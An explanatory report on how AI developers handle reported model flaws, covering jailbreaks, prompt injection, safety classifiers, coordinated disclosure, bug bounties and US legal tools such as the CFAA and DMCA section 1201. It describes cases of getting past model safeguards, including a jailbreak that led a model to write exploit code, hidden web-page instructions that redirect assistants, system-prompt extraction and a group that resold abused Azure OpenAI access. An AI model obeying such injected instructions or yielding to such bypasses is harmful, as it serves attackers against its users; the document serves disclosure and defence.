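# How AI developers respond to reported model flaws: bug bounties, coordinated disclosure and legal threats

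## How flaws in AI models are found, reported and fixed

A flaw in an AI system is any condition or behaviour that allows a breach of the system's safety or security policy, stated or implied. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their models before release, but outsiders, including academics, professional security researchers, hobbyists and criminals, keep finding flaws afterwards. Some report the flaws to the company, which may pay them, agree on a publication date, ignore them, suspend their accounts or threaten legal action. Most of the vocabulary for these dealings, and much of the hostility, comes from software security, where researchers and vendors (the companies that make the product) have argued over the same choices since the late 1980s.

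### Kinds of flaw

The definition above follows *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposed a shared reporting form for the whole industry. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* defines a vulnerability in nearly the same words, but only in relation to security policies. The guide comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that handles reports of software vulnerabilities. An AI model can have a flaw even if no one attacks it. For example, a homework helper has a flaw if it sometimes asks children for their full names when its maker promises that it never does.

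A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, so that the model gives output it should refuse. Those safeguards include separate systems around the model and training that teaches the model itself to refuse, according to a post by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that Parsons (2026) quotes in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*. For example, a publisher might instruct its chatbot never to give away the ending of a detective novel. A reader who finds an odd phrasing that gets the chatbot to reveal the ending has found a jailbreak.

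Many jailbreaks unlock only one behaviour. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. For the publisher's chatbot, it would be one phrasing that gets the chatbot to reveal the ending of every book on the list, along with anything else it should keep back. In the tests behind *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if it got the model to answer all ten forbidden queries.

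Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in material a model reads, to make the model act for the attacker and against its user. For example, a recipe page might contain a hidden instruction for AI assistants to recommend one brand of flour. A user who asks for a summary of the recipe then gets an advertisement, even though they did nothing unusual.

A safety classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a design in which a probe that takes little compute monitors the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a stronger classifier, which examines both sides of the conversation. Classifiers can miss dangerous requests and block harmless ones. To miss fewer, a vendor can set a classifier to block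 even requests that are probably harmless, a buffer that Anthropic calls the safety margin. The publisher's chatbot might then refuse to tell readers who wrote the book.

In December 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on two years of testing. The safeguards on every system it had tested could be bypassed in some way, though protection varied between companies, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*.

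### One report, from discovery to publication

CERT/CC divides the handling of a software vulnerability into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. Reports on AI models go through similar stages. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. A jailbreak of the model is a well-documented example, although the documentation comes from Anthropic itself, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

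Researchers at Amazon found a way of prompting Fable 5 so that it identified a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. People looking for such flaws want to test models without losing their accounts or facing legal threats. Vendors want the testing to avoid real customers and produce as little dangerous material as possible. They usually offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue, report or ban people who research in good faith and within stated rules. It is often unclear whether this promise covers jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), who both work in AI safety research organisations, point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that usage policies forbid probing for harmful outputs. Vendors also often exclude jailbreaks from the security channels to which a safe harbour applies.

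After finding a flaw, reporters want one obvious address to send it to, a short form and an answer. Vendors want detail. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter reached it (through a website, a programming interface or another company's product) and the location, since laws differ. The longest form that the researchers examined had 53 fields and the shortest had seven. Reporters can't count on an answer. Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025, with screenshots of the results, and received only an automated reply. The Amazon finding, by contrast, reached the US government, which on 12 June put export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

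In triage, the vendor reproduces the flaw, decides whether its rules cover it and ranks it against other reports. The vendor wants reports that its staff can reproduce, and not too many worthless ones. The NCSC and the AI Security Institute warned developers in September 2025 that sorting reports could carry significant overheads, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. The reporter wants a high severity rating because credit and payment tend to follow it. Anthropic ran Amazon's task on weaker models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration code. Anthropic put the jailbreak in its minor category. It had an obvious interest in that rating because its product was off the market, though it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government.

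Mitigation is any change that makes a flaw harder to exploit. Reporters mostly want it soon, but the vendor also has to consider its effect on paying customers. For example, Anthropic trained a new classifier to detect the behaviour in Amazon's report, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

After a fix, someone has to try the attack again. CERT/CC gives the reporter a role in confirming the fix, which assures the reporter that the vendor has done more than close the ticket and gives the vendor an outside check. Anthropic said it blocked Amazon's technique over 99% of the time. Researchers from the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, judged them extraordinarily strong.

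Reporters want credit for finding a flaw and want people who run similar models to know about it, while vendors want to choose when it is published and leave out the details of how to exploit it. Anthropic published its account on 30 June, without the prompts, and turned Fable 5 back on a day later. Before publication, a report is usually under embargo, meaning that those who know of the flaw keep it from the public to give the vendor time to fix it. CERT/CC warns that embargoes are more likely to leak as more parties join and time passes. Evidence of active exploitation is a strong reason to end an embargo early.

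### How software security arrived at its rules

In the early years of networked computing, people who found a security flaw in a program told the vendor privately and waited. After the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, showed how exposed the internet was in 1988, the US defence research agency DARPA funded a group to coordinate responses, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier recalled in a newsletter excerpted by the University of Fribourg. That group became CERT/CC, which checked reports, alerted vendors and published the flaws once a fix existed. Schneier (2001) argued in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* that vendors had no reason to hurry because nothing was published before the fix. Many flaws went unfixed for years, and some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to talk about them.

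Full disclosure, the practice of publishing a flaw without waiting for the vendor, grew out of that frustration. The Bugtraq mailing list hosted such disclosures from 1993, after CERT had disappointed people, according to a comment relayed in flyingpenguin's *The Beginning Wasn’t Full-Disclosure*. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* summarises the supporters' belief that users who know everything can protect themselves and press the vendor to act. Publicity pushed vendors to write patches, but it also gave attackers material to work with. In 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the practice "information anarchy" and pointed to worms such as Code Red and Nimda, whose writers had followed researchers' demonstrations.

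Schneier mostly sided with the publishers, but he wanted them to give vendors a few weeks' notice and then publish on the date they had set. He described both camps as trying to shrink the "window of exposure", which is the area under a graph of danger against time. Danger rises as word of a flaw spreads, jumps when someone writes an attack tool that unskilled people can use, and falls as users install the patch, though never to zero. The exploitation window is narrower and easier to measure. It is the time from the first malicious use of a flaw until attackers can no longer exploit it.

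By then, CERT/CC had adopted a compromise. In October 2000 it said it would publish each vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed (CERT/CC, 2000). It would publish sooner if attackers were already using the vulnerability, and later if the fix required changing a standard. It refused to distribute attack code because it believed that such code helped few people and harmed many. The deadline was also meant to give finders a dependable route to publication, since those who saw none often went public on their own to coerce the vendor.

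This led to coordinated disclosure, in which the reporter tells the vendor privately first and publishes later, either on a date they agree on or when a fixed deadline expires (90 days eventually became common). CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* acknowledges that the case may still end in full disclosure if the two sides cannot agree. Microsoft adopted the name in July 2010 in *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, replacing "responsible disclosure" to get away from what it called an "endless debate" with supporters of full disclosure.

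A vendor that wants reports needs at least a vulnerability disclosure programme, which gives people a published channel and rules for reporting flaws but doesn't pay them. A bug bounty pays for accepted reports. Netscape launched one on 10 October 1995 for test versions of its Navigator 2.0 browser, according to a press release reproduced in a mailing-list post, *Bugs Bounty* (1995). It offered $1,000 for a "severe" security flaw and company merchandise for lesser bugs. Netscape decided which flaws were severe, as The Spokesman-Review's *Bag A Bad Bug For Bucks* noted at the time.

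Microsoft was still refusing to pay for vulnerability reports in July 2010, when Google and Mozilla already did, according to MCPmag's *Security Watch* (2010). It began paying in June 2013, when *Heart of Blue Gold* offered up to $100,000 for new techniques against Windows's built-in defences and up to $11,000 for critical flaws in a preview of Internet Explorer 11. The browser bounty covered the preview because many brokers did not buy vulnerabilities in unfinished software, so some researchers withheld their findings until the final release. Ellis and Stevens, who interviewed hackers for *Bounty Everything*, describe a later market in which most bounty work runs through intermediary platforms and hunters have the same insecurity as gig workers.

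Whether a programme pays for reports is separate from how it handles their publication. HackerOne's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* sets out different levels of commitment for programmes on its bounty platform. A programme can commit to handling reports within a reasonable time and coordinating publication with the researcher, or it can make no such commitment.

### Where model flaws part from software bugs

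In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee argued that machine-learning models need their own disclosure process. Models differ from ordinary software in several ways that determine how far the older rules apply.

A software bug usually recurs under the same conditions, but the same jailbreak prompt may work on only one attempt in three, or one in fifty, because a model normally picks its words partly at random. A low success rate protects less than it seems to, because an attacker can retry. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 5% per attempt, twenty attempts give a 64% chance. Real attempts are not fully independent, and the vendor may suspend the account before the twentieth, but retries clearly belong in any assessment. "Fixed" also has a different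 meaning for models, since Anthropic's 99% is a rate, whereas a software vendor would expect the old attack to stop working.

The same jailbreak often works on several vendors' models. Longpre and colleagues call such flaws universal, although a jailbreak is also called universal when it works for a broad range of requests. The web edition of *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) discusses an extreme case. CERT/CC had issued a notice that all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model in small steps, are open to attacks that make them misclassify. It had no vendor to notify, because the inventors of the method had deployed nothing and nobody had a list of the products that used it. With jailbreaks the vendors are at least known, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors,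 so the finder has to notify each one. They try to address this with a form that can send a single report to CERT/CC, government agencies, databases and developers together, as Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains.

The severity of a jailbreak depends on how much its output adds to what an attacker already has, whereas a bug that lets strangers read a company's customer records does the same damage whatever other software can do. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks uses the example of Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell before anyone else could find it would have been severe. A jailbreak that leads a model to it today scores zero because every scanner detects it, even though the model behaves the same way in both cases.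 Prompt injection is more like an ordinary bug in this respect, since a user whose assistant leaks a private file is harmed just as much if other assistants leak too.

Model flaws differ from software flaws most in how they are repaired. A programmer who finds the faulty line of code can usually correct it, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and nobody can point to the faulty ones. A vendor therefore typically trains a classifier or the model itself on examples of the attack, which stops those examples and some similar attacks but leaves the underlying weakness in place. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and adds that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch. How many similar attacks a fix stops is disputed, and it considerably affects how long a reported jailbreak stays useful to attackers.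 Google has said that such problems need long-term work across disciplines; Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

When a vendor hosts a model on servers it controls, a new classifier covers every user as soon as it goes live, whereas makers of boxed software had to wait for millions of people to install a patch. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 likewise applied to every user. Developers have no such control over released weights, the files of learned numbers that anyone can download and run. No one can recall the copies, and whoever runs a copy can leave out the classifiers or retrain the model. The disclosure newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) has urged reporting programmes to take account of such altered copies. For weights already in circulation, an embargo does little more than give the developer time to improve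 the next version and warn people.

### The positions in dispute

Vendors and researchers have responded to these facts with conflicting policies. Some favour legal deterrence, meaning they use or threaten lawsuits, criminal referrals or contract penalties to discourage probing or publication. Google and others exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes and handle them through product feedback and longer-term research. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for certain jailbreak reports and require the finders to keep them secret. Supporters of coordinated disclosure want any secrecy to end on a known date, while supporters of full disclosure oppose secrecy altogether. These groups disagree about whether legal threats stop attackers or mainly honest researchers, whether publishing a flaw shortens the period in which it is exploited or starts it, how long a jailbreak keeps working after it is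 reported, and who should judge its severity.

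## The case for legal deterrence

One argument for using the law against people who break a model's safeguards is that others can use a published jailbreak before the vendor has built and tested a defence. A jailbreak is usually a piece of text, so any reader can copy it within minutes. Microsoft made a similar complaint about software in 2026, when a pseudonymous researcher released attack code for unpatched Windows flaws, some of which attackers then exploited. Microsoft called such releases "never justifiable" and threatened to pursue publishers as well as attackers, according to heise online's *Too many zero-days*.

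The people at risk from testing have usually not agreed to it. A woman whose face turns up in a generated sexual image may never have used the product that made it. Testing also uses computing power that someone else pays for. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, worried that unauthorised research on other companies' servers could impose costs on those companies that are "not trivial" and affect their ability to offer free or cheap services.

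Vendors also have trouble judging intent, because they see only an account, some text and perhaps a payment card. A researcher checking whether a model will write malware and a criminal who wants malware may type the same words, and the criminal can always claim to be a researcher. If a vendor bans all attempts to get past its safeguards, it doesn't have to guess at motives, and people with good reasons can ask for permission first.

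Anthropic believes that no vendor can make a model fully robust to jailbreaks. If so, some attacks will always work despite technical fixes, but penalties might discourage people from looking for them.

The strength of this argument depends on what the law allows a vendor to do. Suppose a student opens a chatbot account in her own name, types a jailbreak into the public chat window, gets a forbidden answer and posts a screenshot.

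### Terms of use and account suspension

To win a claim for breach of contract, the vendor has to show that the student accepted its terms, broke them and caused a loss. The first two are fairly easy to show, since she agreed to the terms when she signed up and they probably forbid bypassing the safeguards. The loss is harder to show because her conversation used very little computing power, and a court would struggle to put a monetary value on the harm from an embarrassing screenshot.

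Suspending a researcher's account is much simpler than suing her. It takes effect at once, and the vendor doesn't need to go to court, prove a loss, or know her real name or country. The Hacking Policy Council, a group that campaigns for legal protection of security research, told the Copyright Office that companies ban email addresses, IP addresses and credit cards, and that researchers feared suspension without any chance to appeal.

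Account suspensions have limited some research without always stopping it. *Masterkey*, a study of jailbreaks on commercial chatbots, left Baidu's Ernie out of its main experiment because repeated failed attempts led to suspensions. It included only a small test of Ernie, but reported no trouble testing chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned Reid Southen after he reported that its output copied existing work. He opened two more accounts and lost those too, along with his subscription fees, but he finished the project. The U.S. Copyright Office discussed both cases.

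A determined person can get around a suspension, and a criminal may find that easier than a researcher does. Someone using a stolen account loses little when the vendor suspends it, while the customer who pays for the account loses access. Suspension is also useless against people who run a model on their own computers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) observed that independent researchers concentrated on Meta's downloadable models partly because nobody could suspend their accounts. Strict enforcement may therefore move scrutiny away from the hosted models that most people use.

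OpenAI's enforcement around its o1 model in September 2024 shows how widely a vendor can apply its terms. The model reasoned at length before answering, but users saw only a summary. OpenAI said it hid the full reasoning partly for competitive advantage and partly to keep the option of monitoring it. Ars Technica reported that within days OpenAI was emailing people who had tried to see more, telling them to stop and warning that they could lose access. Some users said that just mentioning a "reasoning trace" had triggered a warning. Marco Figueroa, who managed a generative AI bug bounty at Mozilla, received one and complained that it hindered his safety research.

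### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US law against hacking, and it allows both prosecutions and civil suits. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) notes that the Act has no exemption for research. The most relevant provisions forbid accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding authorized access. Another provision covers deliberate damage to a computer, but it fits the student's case poorly because her prompt did not change the model.

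*Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) warned that testing a system in breach of its terms of service could by itself violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in some parts of the United States, because appeals courts then disagreed about what the law meant.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's ban on exceeding authorised access in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to search a police database for a licence plate. His job gave him access to the database, but not for that purpose. The court ruled 6–3 in his favour, as the American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* recounts. The court compared access to a gate that is either up or down. A person who may enter a part of the system doesn't break the ban by entering for a bad reason.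 The court left open whether a contract can close the gate or only a technical barrier can.

On the most natural reading, the student had authorized access, because she had an account and the model responded to her prompts. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) calls it "a stretch" to treat such prompting as hacking, since the user neither fakes a password nor breaks through code. It takes the same view of someone who retrains a downloaded model to remove its safeguards, because the developer has already handed over the whole model.

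A vendor could reply that its safeguards restrict access to particular answers, and that a jailbreak bypasses that restriction. Twenty-three AI experts called for legal protection for researchers in March 2024, complaining that it was unclear how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applied to services such as ChatGPT. Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar then took up the problem in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* A year later, *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, citing Albert's work, still described attacks on AI as a significant open question under the CFAA.

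In a February 2024 motion to dismiss The New York Times's copyright infringement lawsuit, OpenAI described the newspaper's tests of ChatGPT as hacking. The accusation was part of OpenAI's defense, so the court didn't have to decide whether prompting a chatbot broke the CFAA.

A vendor can strengthen its legal position by telling a particular person to stay out. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that Power Ventures violated the Act by continuing to access Facebook's computers after Facebook told it by letter to stop. If the vendor bans the student and she returns through a new account, her position is closer to Power Ventures' than to Van Buren's. However, *Power Ventures* predates *Van Buren* and concerned a business collecting data through its users' accounts.

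To sue, the vendor would ordinarily also have to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. A reported flaw can be expensive to repair, and if the repair cost counts towards that sum, the vendor could use it to bring a claim against the person who reported the flaw. Pfefferkorn (2022), in *Shooting the Messenger*, examined whether repair costs count in the case of disclosed software vulnerabilities.

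Criminal charges against the student are less likely. According to the law firm Proskauer, Justice Department policy bars prosecutors from charging someone with exceeding authorised access solely for breaking the terms of a web service open to the public. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing.

### Section 1201 and the missing exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (1998) prohibits people from circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film disc. A vendor would need to show that a copyrighted work lay behind its safeguards, that users normally had to supply something, such as a password, to reach it, and that the student had bypassed, disabled or otherwise defeated the control.

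Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the Register's recommendation. In the round that ended in 2024, Jonathan Weiss requested one for research into bias in generative models. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics wanted it to cover research into other harmful outputs too, under the name of "trustworthiness" research. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote in support of such research. Opponents included an association of app developers, which thought the request had no clear limits. Organisations that license copy protection for discs also objected, because they feared that the exemption might extend to Blu-ray players with AI features.

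In October 2024, Perlmutter recommended refusing the exemption, mainly because she thought section 1201 probably didn't prohibit the research. On jailbreaks, she reasoned that safeguards don't "effectively control access" in the law's sense, because users need no special information or process to get past them, and an almost endless variety of ordinary prompts already gets through. She also reasoned that a jailbreak doesn't disable the safeguards because, as far as the evidence showed, the system processes it like any other prompt.

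She reached the same conclusion about people who open new accounts after a ban. Most federal district courts have held that using valid login details without permission is not circumvention, because the login system works as designed. Breaking into the login system itself could still violate section 1201. She also thought the Act did not cover the described ways of dealing with rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send in a given time. One way was to wait longer between requests.

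The supporters had also failed to prove that the law was causing their difficulties. They offered no example of research abandoned because of section 1201. Perlmutter thought the obstacle was the vendors' control of their own services, which an exemption would not change. She also worried that granting one might imply that similar research without an exemption was illegal. The Librarian accepted her recommendation, and Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office stressed that the refusal was not a judgement on the research itself, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

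The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which the Register must consult, supported an exemption. It agreed with her about new accounts and rate limits, but disagreed about using jailbreaks to extract a system prompt, the hidden instructions that vendors often give a model and train it not to reveal. The agency thought this would be circumvention. It also gave more weight than she did to academics' statements that section 1201 discouraged their research.

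The Hacking Policy Council had asked for confirmation that section 1201 doesn't cover common testing methods, so it got part of what it wanted. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* argues that researchers who face a section 1201 threat over these methods may now have grounds to call it baseless. But they have no formal exemption, a court could disagree with the Register, and the CFAA still applies. The decision makes section 1201 a weak basis for a vendor to threaten someone like the student.

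The next round of exemptions is under way. In April 2026 the code-sharing site GitHub was asking developers which issues to press, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026). Petitions closed on 24 August, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) lists a request to renew the exemption for good-faith security research. On 28 October the office said it intended to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which it would consider afresh.

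The U.S. Copyright Office has sorted the remaining requests into ten classes and set 7 December 2026 as the deadline for supporters' evidence (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). That overview mentions a class on repair but doesn't give the subjects of the others, so it doesn't show whether the office is considering AI research again. Even a successful request could only permit people to circumvent a control, because exemptions can't lift the separate ban on supplying tools for doing so (U.S. Copyright Office, *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works*, 2026).

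### Defamation and trade secrets

A vendor can also claim that what a researcher publishes is defamatory. Defamation requires a false statement of fact that harms the vendor's reputation, made to other people with at least some carelessness about the truth. If the student posts a genuine screenshot and describes it accurately, she has a complete defence. Her defence would be weaker if she said the chatbot had leaked a customer's address when the model had made it up. Models invent such details often enough that a researcher should check them before publishing.

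US trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The vendor must also show that someone acquired, used or disclosed the secret improperly, for example by stealing it or breaking a duty of confidence. Federal law does not treat reverse engineering as an improper way to acquire a secret. Most jailbreaks produce forbidden answers without revealing the vendor's secrets, but one that extracts a system prompt or a model's hidden reasoning might reveal them. OpenAI could cite its o1 warnings as evidence that it had tried to protect the model's reasoning.

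In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which makes an AI search service for doctors, brought a trade-secret claim against a competitor, Pathway Medical, in a federal court in Massachusetts. It alleged that Pathway had used crafted prompts to extract OpenEvidence's system prompt. Such a claim is better suited to a rival than to a student who has no competing product. Someone who has promised confidentiality in return for a bounty is at greater legal risk than that student, because publication could break the promise.

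### Microsoft's suit over Azure OpenAI

The best example of a vendor using these laws against abusers is Microsoft's lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia federal court in December 2024, and the court unsealed the case the following month. The case concerned the Azure OpenAI Service, which gives businesses access to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's servers. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the group collected customers' login credentials from public sources, used them to get into accounts, altered what the services could do and resold access. Buyers generated content that included sexual images of celebrities made without their consent. Information Security Buzz reports that some members developed the tools, others distributed them and users made the images.

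Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* relied on the CFAA, section 1201 and the Lanham Act, a federal trademark law. It also alleged racketeering and, under Virginia law, trespass and interference with Microsoft's business. Microsoft's CFAA claim was much stronger than any it could bring against the student, because the defendants used other people's accounts and had no access of their own. The section 1201 claim was more doubtful, at least where it depended on stolen credentials. Two months earlier, Perlmutter had noted that most district courts did not consider unauthorised use of valid credentials to be circumvention.

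The court issued a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the group depended on. Microsoft said that after the seizure, members began blaming one another and some posted personal information about its lawyers. Several suspected members emailed the lawyers to accuse others.

In February 2025 Microsoft asked to amend the complaint to name four developers: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. Microsoft was then preparing to refer members to law enforcement in the United States and abroad, and reported no arrests or damages. A month earlier, Schneier had written in *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against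 AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme* (2025) that he was unsure the suit would matter in the end but considered it a positive move.

### Whom the tools can reach

Microsoft's suit shows that a vendor can act against anonymous attackers abroad. Microsoft sued ten unknown defendants and had named four within about two months. Although a US court has little practical power over someone in Iran, it can order companies in the United States to hand over records or disable a website. The group was vulnerable to such orders because it ran a business. It needed a place to sell access, and its dealings with customers left evidence for Microsoft to follow.

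Legal action seems more promising against the trade in bypassed models than against individual jailbreaks. A person who quietly uses a jailbreak for fraud is much harder to reach than a seller, because they may need only one account for a short time, and a vendor would rarely find it worthwhile to go to court to identify them. If they expect never to be sued, the threat of a lawsuit is unlikely to deter them.

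Vendors can sometimes have a tool removed without finding out who wrote it. GitHub, for example, receives requests to take down code that allegedly circumvents access controls. According to Help Net Security, GitHub counted more such claims in 2025 than in any earlier year it has reported, although a few very large takedowns account for much of the increase. If the Copyright Office is right about jailbreaks, however, a section 1201 request would have no sound basis against code that only stores or sends them.

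To sue only attackers, a vendor needs good evidence of intent. The text of a prompt is a poor guide, but stolen credentials, resold access and identifiable victims are better signs. Microsoft had all three in the Storm-2139 case, so it didn't need to guess why the group had bypassed its safeguards. A vendor could sue only when it has this kind of evidence, which would help it avoid suing a student who meant no harm.

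That policy would still not prevent the harm that motivated the argument for deterrence. If the student publishes a universal jailbreak, criminals can use it even if she didn't mean to help them. Yet the vendor has no strong claim against her if she used her own account and described the results truthfully. It can suspend her account, but by then the jailbreak is public. It can also threaten a lawsuit it would probably lose, hoping that the cost of a defence will silence her. Such threats work best on people who can be identified and have something to lose, so they are badly suited to deterring anonymous criminals.

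Vendors can reduce this problem by stating in advance whom they will pursue, most formally through a safe harbour. After its 2026 threats over the Windows flaws, Microsoft said it had no intention of acting against people for conducting or publishing security research, but reserved the right to work with law enforcement when someone breaks the law and harms its customers. *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure* (Simpson, 2026) argues that Microsoft should have made this distinction from the start.

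## The case for keeping jailbreaks out of vulnerability programmes

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) run bug bounties, but they don't pay for ordinary jailbreaks. They treat harmful output from a chatbot as a content problem for their product and safety teams, and reserve bounties for faults that let an attacker reach other people's data or accounts. Google has explained its reasons at some length, while the other two have mostly just published the rule.

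### What the three vendors accept

Google opened its bounty to generative AI in October 2023 and excluded jailbreaks from the start. Its scope table also excluded harm "already possible with other tools", such as getting a dangerous answer that is already online (Google, 2023). In October 2025 Google set up a separate AI programme, which does not cover jailbreaks, prompt injections or "alignment issues". According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, this is because Google doesn't think a reward programme is "the right format" for problems of content. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that Google "cares deeply" about these problems but wants people to use the feedback tools inside its products. The bounty changes Google announced in autumn 2026 concerned other matters.

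On its scope page in April 2026, Meta asked for reports of "integral privacy or security issues" in its language models, such as a way to extract their training data. The page doesn't mention jailbreaks. Their exclusion follows from the narrow scope, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave list Meta among the companies that explicitly exclude them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities*, which compares developers' programmes, described the same limits in July 2025.

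In February 2026, xAI divided flaws into two groups in the security contact file on its website. "Model safety issues (prompt injection, jailbreaking, etc)" went to the safety team by email, while product security issues went to a HackerOne programme that paid between $250 and $20,000. The division was still in place in August 2026, after the company had changed its name, when Barton-Cooper and Gleave quoted the bounty's rule as "model issues are out of scope for this program".

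### Why jailbreaks fit a bounty badly

*Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, published by Google in 2024, gives the fullest defence of the exclusion. It points out that a jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person who typed it, so its effect on users is hard to assess. For example, a reader who gets a publisher's chatbot to reveal a novel's ending spoils it only for himself, whereas a bug that exposes the publisher's customer database harms uninvolved customers, whom the triage team can count. xAI's bounty has a similar rule against "self-exploitation", meaning flaws that affect only the person using them.

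Google pays only the first person to report each flaw, so it also has to decide whether two reports describe the same one. Two software reports are usually duplicates if the same patch fixes both. When two people jailbreak a model with differently worded prompts, there is no patch to compare, and Google found it hard to write a fair rule. It also thought that a model might have an infinite number of jailbreaks, so a vendor could keep paying for the same weakness indefinitely. OpenAI gave a similar reason on its Bugcrowd page in 2024, writing that model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", though it has since paid for some jailbreaks.

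Random variation in a model's responses makes reports laborious to check. Google's staff sometimes couldn't reproduce a flaw even with a well-written report and a clear video. They couldn't tell whether they were doing something wrong, the report was mistaken or the behaviour appeared only about once in a hundred attempts. At that rate, a tester needs about 300 independent attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it appears half the time, five attempts are enough. Closely related models can also respond differently to the same prompt, and a flaw may disappear and come back as the vendor adjusts the model.

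Triage teams already had many reports to review before anyone proposed adding jailbreaks. Meta's *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025) reported nearly 10,000 submissions that year and awards for nearly 600, so about 94% earned nothing. AI tools have since made reports much easier to write. In November 2026, Google's *Expanding Transparency* reported that duplicate reports had reached 15 times the 2023 level and that the average report had tripled in length. According to Markovic's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026), Google had already stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty on 1 October, after invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. Anyone with a chatbot account can try to produce a jailbreak without reading any code, so paying for jailbreaks might make the problem worse.

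However, those reports concerned ordinary software, and Google's first year of AI rewards was fairly quiet, with just over 140 reports about generative AI. About one in six led a product team to make a change, close to the rate across its bounties. These figures predate the surge in AI-written reports, and Google wasn't paying for jailbreaks, so they are a poor guide to how many people would submit jailbreaks for money now.

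### How 264 vendors treat AI flaws

The best evidence on how many vendors share this view comes from *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, by Piao, Li and Woods (2025) of the University of Edinburgh. They identified 264 companies from lists of AI products by the market research firm Gartner, and found 168 disclosure policies by searching bounty platforms, search engines and the companies' websites. Two of the researchers independently labelled a sample of 100 passages about AI and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa was 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement). One of them then labelled the rest.

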